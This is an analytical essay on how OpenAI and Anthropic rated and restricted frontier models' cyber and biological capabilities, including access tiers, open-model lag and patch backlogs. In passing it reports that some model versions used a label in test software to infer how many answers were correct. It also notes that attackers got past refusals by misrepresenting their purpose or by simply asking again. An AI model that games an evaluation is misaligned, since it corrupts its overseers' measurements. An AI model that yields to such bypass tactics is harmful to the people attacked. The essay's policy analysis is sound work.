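There is a fairly good case that OpenAI declared High about two months too late. Under its 2025 definition, a model qualifies if it can automate either full cyber operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Irregular had found GPT-5.2-Codex strong at both discovery and exploitation, but OpenAI placed that model below High and did not declare High until GPT-5.3-Codex. By September 2025, attackers were already using a rival's model for most of the tactical work in real intrusions. OpenAI could answer that Irregular had also found GPT-5.2-Codex unable to carry out a full operation, but the definition requires only one of the two capabilities.

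High looks like a defensible rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol helped to breach Hugging Face after OpenAI had said the model couldn't carry out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The breach is weaker evidence that Critical also came late than it first appears, because hundreds of agents took part and Forlini reports that another, unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, played a key role. Hugging Face's network also may not have been hardened in the framework's sense. Sol's failures on Zero Energy further support the High rating.

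A better complaint is that OpenAI may have applied safeguards too late during Astra's development. Before tightening its controls on 7 August, OpenAI did some of its work with the model under weaker ones. In the system card, it acknowledges that its framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even inside the company. Nobody has said when Astra crossed the threshold, but if it had already done so in July, those safeguards were late. Requiring safeguards when a company can't rule out a capability gives early protection only if the company tests early and often.

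OpenAI answers that the precautionary approach exists to avoid this problem. It announced its August conclusion the day after reaching it, before it had finished testing, saying that the public and security researchers should know about a possible shift. It also pointed out that it had written the framework in 2023, long before any model came near these levels. All of that is true, but announcing the conclusion promptly does not show that OpenAI reached it quickly.

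### Did they serve marketing?

The companies stood to gain commercially from these declarations. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. A model declared capable of breaking into well-protected systems is easier to sell to the people who protect them, and restricting access can make it more desirable. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Sceptics had already accused Anthropic of commercial motives over Mythos Preview, which it announced together with a programme for large corporate partners.

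The declarations also had drawbacks for the companies. OpenAI delayed a flagship product, received complaints about interrupted work, and released a successor that was worse at permitted security tasks. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model. A company that wanted only publicity could have described the same skills in a launch post without adopting a formal rating that obliged it to act. Mozilla and AISI have also confirmed enough of the results to show that the companies did not invent the capabilities.

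Accusations of lateness and of marketing could both be true of a company that delayed a burdensome rating until it had a product to sell with it. The Critical designation partly fits that pattern, since it came two days before the release, when the safeguards and access tiers were ready. The August notice fits it badly, because OpenAI had nothing to sell yet, its models had just broken into another company, and the announcement committed it to pausing its own work.

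## Why biological risk was treated more cautiously

For most of 2025, developers put their strongest safeguards on models because of biology, not hacking. Anthropic applied ASL-3, the safety level above its default, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not yet rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy had no cyber threshold. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses and runs code by itself, as High in biology. It took the same step for cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex almost seven months later.

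### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that a successor might need more protection. It therefore applied the safeguards to Opus 4 early, partly to practise using them, and said it might remove them if later tests showed the model did not need them.

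Some of the safeguards were classifiers that checked requests and replies and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic said these measures did not aim to address anything else. It also had more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Those controls would make it harder to steal the model for hacking, so a rule written for biology gave some protection against cyber misuse too.

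OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) allows a closer comparison because it assesses one model in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small gains could together put a model over it.

The biology results were mixed. Every model OpenAI compared beat the average human score of 40% on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but all of them scored below the median expert's 42% on a test of fixing laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent and thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They said a beginner would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even a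 semi-experienced person back by months.

In cyber, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3. It could complete OpenAI's two simulated networks only when testers gave it part of the solution. The cyber tests had therefore shown an important limit to the model's abilities, but the biology tests hadn't settled whether it had one in that field.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards, not just because it lacked dangerous capabilities. *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI made the same decision about the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August.

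| Model | Date | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution | No threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Known weapons: unclear, so safeguards applied. Novel weapons: threshold not crossed | No threshold, but withheld from general release |
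| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High, as a precaution | Critical |

### When a suspicion is enough

It can be consistent to act on a slight suspicion in one field and wait for better evidence in another. Let p be the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the good uses they block. The safeguards are worth having when

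p × H > C, or p > C / H.

As a hypothetical example, if biology safeguards on a dangerous model would prevent harm worth 50 times their cost, a company should adopt them once it thinks there is a 2% chance that its model is dangerous. If cyber safeguards would prevent harm worth only 5 times their cost, the company can wait until that chance reaches 20%. The main reasons for treating biology more cautiously are claims about the chance that a model is dangerous, the harm that safeguards would prevent, or the cost of the safeguards. Developers stated some of those reasons themselves. Others are inferences by commentators, or by anyone comparing the two sets of rules.

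### Deaths and irreversibility

The first reason was the severity of the harm. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI cited "the stakes" and said it did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Anthropic similarly called the weapons covered by its rule the most dangerous categories.

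The contrast with hacking is mostly an inference. A contagious disease spreads beyond its first victims, and deaths are irreversible, while damaged computer systems can often be restored from backups. AI Lab Watch expected small cases of cyber misuse to come to light before large ones, but a developer may get no such warning before a biological attack.

But cyberattacks can kill people too. An attack that shuts down a region's hospitals can keep patients from getting urgent treatment, and one that causes a long power cut in winter can stop heating and water pumps. Some malicious software spreads by itself, as a disease does. OpenAI's framework also counts very large financial losses as severe harm, so a cyberattack can qualify without killing anyone.

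This objection is a good reason to have a cyber threshold, but it doesn't show that the worst cyberattack would be as bad as the worst biological attack. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19", and it is hard to describe a plausible cyberattack on that scale. It is much less clear which kind of attack should be expected to do more harm in an ordinary year, since criminals break into organisations all the time and biological attacks are rare.

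### The number of new attackers

Both companies said they worried about beginners. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that the capability could "greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this sort of damage. It compared what people with money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise, could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High in biology. The concern was "novice uplift", and he said models were not yet creating completely unknown threats. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI thought such help could make biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups more likely and more frequent.

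There are already many capable hackers, and Microsoft alone was tracking more than 300 groups in 2024. One could infer that a few more attackers would change less in hacking than in a field where almost nobody has the skill.

Counting attackers is misleading in cyber because one person with a capable model can attack many victims quickly. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September 2026 report targeted 42 organisations. OpenAI's threat model for biology, by contrast, assumes an attacker who uses the model persistently for weeks or months, and the attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. OpenAI calls those barriers real but "not absolute". Far more people want to steal money than to start an epidemic, so making hacking easier would tempt many more people than making biological attacks easier.

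On this premise, cyberattacks are probably more numerous than biological attacks, and biology is worse mainly because a single successful attack could kill so many people. The argument about new attackers adds little unless the argument about deaths is also right.

### Whether defence keeps up

Anthropic gave its clearest reason for treating biological and cyber risk differently in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" for biological and related weapons, but allowed for "the potential use of similar capabilities for defensive purposes" in cyber.

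The first statement is about a lack of evidence that defence will improve enough, and the second is about the possibility that it will, so neither is a finding. Anthropic could have believed both while knowing equally little about the two fields. It responded to the uncertainty by choosing safeguards in biology and waiting in cyber.

That choice is sensible because a software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, while a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. Still, AI can help with biological defense. OpenAI's 2025 post called for better screening of synthetic DNA orders and earlier detection of new pathogens, and its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued that AI could help experts identify threats sooner and develop countermeasures. This weakens Anthropic's premise without refuting it, because much of the delay comes from trials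 and manufacturing, which a better model may not speed up much.

Equipment that nobody can patch is the more serious difficulty. A hospital scanner or power station controller may stay in use for decades after its maker stops issuing updates, or its owner may be unable to switch it off to install one. If a model finds a flaw in such a machine, an attacker can use it immediately, while the owner has to isolate or replace the machine. So even if AI helps cyber defenders on average, which is disputed, it may still help attackers more in the places where an attack would do the most harm.

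### The price of caution

Security skills are also part of everyday programming, which is much of what these companies sell, so developers have a commercial reason to keep cyber restrictions light. This is an inference, since neither company gave this reason in its 2025 policy documents, but OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent show why the commercial cost of restrictions would differ between biology and cybersecurity.

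OpenAI used two filters. A fast one picked out conversations about biology, and a slower one checked those for dangerous help. In testing, about 26% of the conversations the first filter picked out were not about biology. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of what the second filter flagged was outside the categories it was meant to catch. OpenAI accepted these errors to miss fewer dangerous requests.

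Most customers rarely discuss virology, so they would seldom notice a first filter that picks out conversations about it. A similar filter for cyber would have to pick out conversations about software flaws, which programmers discuss routinely. At the same error rates, it would interrupt far more paid work, including the work of people fixing those flaws.

Biologists can fairly object that caution hindered their work too. OpenAI gave the general public only high-level answers about some legitimate experiments, and delays to vaccine research can lead to deaths. C should include useful work lost in any field. A developer's lost revenue is a weaker excuse, because the public bears much of the risk and doesn't share the profit.

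### What a developer can check

OpenAI said in 2025 that its biology assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Companies can't test this directly by giving a beginner a dangerous virus, so they use written questions or harmless laboratory tasks and have to guess how far success on those would carry over to real weapons work. In cyber, a tester can run an exploit and see whether it works.

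This contrast helps explain the different verdicts on ChatGPT agent. A company may reasonably wait for a clear answer if it can get one, but otherwise it has more reason to act on "cannot rule out". The argument is weaker because developers did not always test for the right thing. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's cyber tests mostly measured what a model could do by itself, so they couldn't show what people might achieve by directing it, as the GTG-1002 hackers did with Claude.

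The difficulty in biology remains. OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that setting a cutoff was "difficult" for three of the four tests it now uses for Critical biological capability. It chose provisional cutoffs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It was also retiring an older test, partly because some versions of the model had used a label in the test's software to work out how many answers were correct.

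### How far the order reversed in 2026

By April 2026, cyber capability had led to the tightest restriction. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, whereas for biology it limited what the model would answer. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether the model had passed the threshold for helping with known biological weapons. It thought the model might save even experts substantial time. With its classifiers applied, it judged the remaining risk very low but not negligible.

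Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the separate threshold for novel weapons. In one trial, biology PhDs tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, but none produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model when it worked with tools. Anthropic expected the risk from novel weapons to remain low even if it released the model to everyone, so biological risk was not the reason it withheld the model from the public.

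In August, OpenAI applied to cyber the "cannot rule out" reasoning it had used for biology a year earlier, this time at the Critical level. It then declared Astra Critical in cyber but kept the model at High in biology, still as a precaution. Astra exceeded the cutoffs on three of the four High-level tests, though two of those may be saturated, and it passed none of the four Critical-level tests. OpenAI said that laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion.

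Judging by the scores, the verdicts diverged because cyber skills had improved much faster than biological skills. On one Critical-level test, predicting how well variants of a gene-delivery virus will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, against a cutoff of 0.600. On another, about coronaviruses entering animal cells, the best Astra version scored 0.45 and Sol 0.43, against a cutoff of 0.75. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, did find some gains. When asked to reproduce published biological AI models, Astra reached 83% of their original performance, up from 69% for Sol. But it did worse than Sol on SecureBio's hardest test of biological knowledge.

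The reversal was only partial, because neither company relaxed its biological safeguards. The ratings also use separate scales, so a model rated "Critical" in cyber is not necessarily more dangerous than one rated "High" in biology. A model that helped a novice make a known pathogen could cause more deaths than one that broke into hardened computers. OpenAI's finding that Astra is below Critical in biology depends on indirect tests with provisional cutoffs, so it is less certain than the finding that ChatGPT agent couldn't get through a simulated network.

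### Evidence about risk, or ease of setting a rule?

OpenAI's decision in July 2025 followed from evidence, because it tested the same model in both fields and got a clear negative only in cyber. But the threshold for High was more demanding in cyber. A model was High in biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice, while both of the framework's examples of High in cyber required automation. In biology, OpenAI mentions a model doing the whole job without human intervention only at the Critical level. If OpenAI had asked whether ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a beginner break into a company, the model's failures when it attacked a network alone would not have settled the question.

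The evidence mattered less at Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold mainly because it was uncertain where to put one. Yet in a note to its biological threshold, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" there too, and that it kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities instead. In 2026 it conceded that its threshold for novel weapons, read very literally, might already cover Mythos Preview and many other models. The biological safeguard was easier to settle than the threshold, since Anthropic could block a narrow set of material that few customers needed.

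Anthropic could have made a similar list for cyber, starting with the three examples already in its policy. It could also have set the bar higher than in biology and attached milder safeguards, such as the access limits it was already considering. The worst biological attacks would be more severe than the worst cyberattacks, which is a good reason to have acted on biology first and on weaker evidence. But it doesn't explain why one company had no cyber threshold at all and the other set a stricter test for cyber than for biology. Those differences had more to do with which rules and safeguards were easy to write than with evidence that hacking could safely be left for later.

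## The case that defenders gain more than attackers

Anthropic set no cyber threshold in 2025 partly because defenders might be able to use the same abilities as attackers. Developers have leaned on that idea more heavily as their models have become more dangerous. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The skill that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders.
2. Defenders can get the skill first.
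3. Defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can use them.
4. Therefore, releasing the model lowers the overall risk.

If defenders get the skill first only because the developer keeps everyone else out, the premises support only a restricted release. Anthropic drew this narrower conclusion in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its May report on the programme that gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Epoch AI likewise thought that if everyone had these abilities, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

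OpenAI and Anthropic had little need to argue that defenders gain more than attackers from GPT-4 or Claude 3, because they thought those models gave attackers little help. The argument became important as they judged later models more capable. Anthropic used it in November 2025, when it disclosed that spies had used Claude. A month later, OpenAI forecast High capability and promised vetted access for defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argued for giving trusted defenders the best models before attackers could use AI at scale. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) called cybersecurity "inherently dual use", and gave this as the reason both for blocking most cyber work by ordinary customers and for vetting people who need to do such work.

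### Who gets which functions

According to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), Anthropic initially invited only about 40 organisations to Project Glasswing. It chose companies that build or maintain software many others depend on, since one fix protects all of the software's users. In October it merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals. The merged programme has three tiers, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August.

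| Access | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general | Any customer | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, looking for flaws in one's own source code, sorting security alerts |
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
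| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only, such as security testing firms | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A few organisations that Anthropic vets with the US government | Also tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations | General models without the outer cyber filters |
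| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Those whose authorised work includes advanced research or simulated attacks | Models trained for security work, which rarely refuse |

How much the safeguards block depends heavily on the access tier. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of Irregular's ten multi-stage attack scenarios under each tier's safeguards. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

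OpenAI tested its models with requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the security model that OpenAI offered through Daybreak Red in August, answered 95%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses most of these requests, so a defender who needs a working exploit gains almost nothing from Blue. Blue is presumably much more useful for everyday defence, which this test didn't measure.

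A developer often can't tell from the wording of a request who is asking, so it has to judge the customer. In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber helps to write a program that gets around a computer's password protection and decrypts the files that keep a person logged in to websites. A thief would need such a program, but a security tester might too. OpenAI checks members' identity, monitors their use and requires legal statements about it. It also began requiring individual members to log in with a physical security key, which is a sensible precaution because attackers had already used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

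Some people also get these abilities indirectly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into their products and services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a similar arrangement. This is probably the only way an organisation like the library would benefit soon, because it has no security team to apply for a tier.

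### Whether one skill helps both sides equally

A model that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and so is one that writes exploits. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it immediately. Mythos Preview also helped one of Anthropic's partner banks to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, a defensive use that didn't involve finding flaws in code.

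However, attackers can succeed with fewer discoveries than defenders. If the library's website has ten serious flaws, an attacker needs to find only one that works, while its maintainers have to find and fix all ten. A model that finds each flaw half the time would almost certainly give the attacker a way in, but would leave the maintainers unaware of about five flaws.

A defender's search is most valuable if it finds the same flaws that attackers would find, and there is some evidence that different searches overlap. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,650 duplicates among the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had listed publicly by November. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, treats the duplicates as a failure of the project because other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But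 if other defenders can find the same flaws independently, attackers probably can too, so the flaws are worth fixing and delay is dangerous. The overlap with attackers could be smaller than the count suggests, since some of the duplicates may repeat Anthropic's own findings.

Developers have measured how much their models help attackers much more thoroughly than how much they help defenders. Of the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, only one explicitly tests defence, by asking models to write rules that detect intrusions. The evidence for the claim that defenders gain more therefore comes mostly from partners' reports and the number of flaws fixed.

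### How long the head start lasts

Vetted access gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. The most obvious source is an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the lag behind closed models "a preparation time" for defenders and puts it at 4 to 7 months for two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

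The estimate combines different skills, and the lag varies between them. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time. DeepSeek's lag in running whole operations was therefore probably longer than the headline figure.

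AISI also warned that its finding can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Some evidence comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards, which worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July and planned to make open-weight. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. On average it reached step 17 of 32, about as far as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never got its own code to run, while the leading models did so on about 20. The leading models' head start is evidently longer in writing exploits than in attacking a weakly defended network.

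Safeguards on open models offer little protection in the meantime, because users can remove them. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Price isn't much of a barrier either. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although the extra attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same point every time.

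Attackers may not have to wait for an open model. The group behind the GTG-1002 campaign used Claude by misrepresenting what it was doing, so the defenders' head start also depends on how well the safeguards on closed models prevent misuse. Many defenders also start late. A small security firm that first got a Mythos model in October had waited six months longer than the first Glasswing partners, which would use up most or all of a 4-to-7-month lead.

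### Patching capacity

By May, Anthropic wrote, progress in software security was limited by how quickly people could check, report and patch flaws, and no longer by how quickly they could find them. Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had patched 75. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down.

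Anthropic said that fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. That average presumably includes only flaws that had already been fixed. If so, it is too optimistic, because the easy fixes come first and the 455 unpatched flaws would raise the average as they were fixed. Anthropic reasonably pointed out that most of its reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, but it also called the low number of patches "a genuine problem".

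How much this matters depends on how the time needed to clear a backlog compares with the head start:

weeks to clear = flaws waiting / (flaws fixed per week − new flaws reported per week).

The workloads in this illustration are invented. A group of maintainers has 500 findings to fix, and no more arrive. At 50 a week, they finish in 10 weeks, well before an open model catches up, since AISI measured a lead of roughly 17 to 30 weeks. At 20 a week, they need 25 weeks and may not finish in time. If 10 new findings also arrive each week, the times rise to 12.5 and 50 weeks.

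Anthropic's published totals allow a rough comparison between how fast flaws are reported and how fast maintainers patch them. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted the company's dashboard for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches for 2 November. If Anthropic counted the same way on both dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while about 149 new reports arrived, and the number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The reports went to 680 projects, so the average project received only seven or eight, and many reports were recent, minor or wrong. Even so, the open-source backlog was growing, and the case that defenders gain more depends on it shrinking.

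VulnCheck described a much worse result, with 217 fixes for 37,966 findings and only 15 new fixes since September, and called it "a staggering failure". Cornelißen shows that the 217 are only the entries marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list. The 37,966 findings are also a poor basis for judging maintainers, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of them to anyone. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws it had reported. Anthropic caused the rest of the delay because it couldn't check its findings fast enough.

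Organisations that fix their own code patch it faster than open-source projects do. Business customers used an Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 30 times the open-source rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. But even large partners seem to have found flaws much faster than they fixed them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from partners between April and July, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches so far. Those figures came from 33 organisations, and the number of patches is about 7% of the number of flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, and owners may sensibly leave minor ones alone, so partners could have fixed a much higher share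 of the dangerous flaws.

### What the reports cost maintainers

In October, Anthropic began OSS Scanner, a service that sends open-source projects findings that no person has checked. Reports arrive sooner because maintainers do the checking. Projects must request the service, and according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with verified reports.

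Whether the service saves work depends on the quality of its reports, and the evidence on that conflicts. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates. Arapov thought Anthropic's reports were as good as people's, and sometimes better. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Both results could be accurate, because curl may have had few real flaws left to find, and the testers looked only at findings rated high or critical.

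Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real covers only the 17% or so that outside firms had reviewed, and the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. A real but trivial flaw still takes up a maintainer's time, particularly if the report exaggerates its severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who worked through the list in order of Claude's ratings would use much of the head start on flaws that could have waited.

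Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own, far smaller project reported 120 flaws after checking each one, and by its account, maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Money may also help, and Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. But the credits pay for model use, and the scarcest resource is the time of people who know the code.

### Refusals and machines that nobody can patch

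Refusals can reduce defenders' head start. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters block legitimate defensive work, and Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from several companies' models. Jared Atkinson, of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less often, needed less than a day for tasks that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks. Refusals had evidently hindered defenders, but his comment, which OpenAI chose to publish, doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals and how much from a better model.

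The safeguards on closed models mostly burden people who follow the rules. An independent researcher can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, and an organisation may wait a few weeks for it, while a criminal can use an open model without waiting. If the safeguards are strict and open models are only months behind, an unapproved defender could end up with worse tools than the attacker. That is a good reason to approve defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to drop the safeguards, because they keep the strongest abilities away from most attackers until open models catch up.

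A patch also gives no protection until it is installed, and it can increase the danger for organisations that are slow to install it, because attackers can study what it changed. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take offline older systems they can't scan, patch or monitor properly.

That advice is hard to follow for medical and industrial equipment that nobody can patch or easily switch off. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of power and water systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Anthropic seems to accept this, since its programme for critical infrastructure includes on-site engineers as well as access to models (Anthropic, 2026).

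### The long run and the transition

Developers often claim both that software will eventually become safer and that defenders will gain more than attackers while both groups are getting these tools. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

There is a good case that defenders will gain more in the long run, because a developer can scan a program before selling it, while an attacker usually has to wait until it is public. If models catch most flaws before release, attackers will have fewer to use, however good their own models are. Anthropic said it was "confident" that Glasswing could help bring about a world with much less hacking, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders". But programmers keep writing new code, and GPT-6 Cyber still found serious flaws in Firefox after several earlier models had searched it, so nobody knows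 how soon flaws will become scarce.

The evidence for the transition claim is much weaker, and Anthropic doesn't really defend it. In May it wrote that a period of fast discovery and slow patching "presents new risks", and in October it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Its position here is fairly close to that of its critics. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned in April that attackers would gain disproportionately because organisations had not designed their patching for this many flaws.

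There is more disagreement about whether outsiders should believe the reported benefits. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a sound reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but that reason doesn't apply to summary figures, such as how long each partner took to fix its serious flaws.

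Government agencies have been less interested in whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. AISI presents the lag as a short period in which to prepare, and Haigh says the tools to protect Britain from AI-powered attacks already exist but organisations must adopt them far more urgently. If he is right, the outcome depends less on who has the better model than on whether ordinary organisations adopt security measures they have put off for years.

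VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time. Testing these explanations would require data on when each flaw was found, when its patch was released and widely installed, and when attackers first used the flaw. The data would have to include flaws that are still open. If attackers rarely used flaws that stayed open for months, the backlog of unpatched flaws would be less dangerous than it looks.

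AISI could also give an open model the code that Glasswing partners had searched, as it was before they fixed it, and count how many of the same flaws the model found. If it found most of them, every week of delay in patching would matter a great deal. Developers could also compare break-ins at organisations that got early access with those at similar organisations that did not. Large companies with good security teams were the most likely to get access, so for a fair comparison developers would need to match organisations carefully, or choose at random among qualified applicants when a programme has too many to admit.
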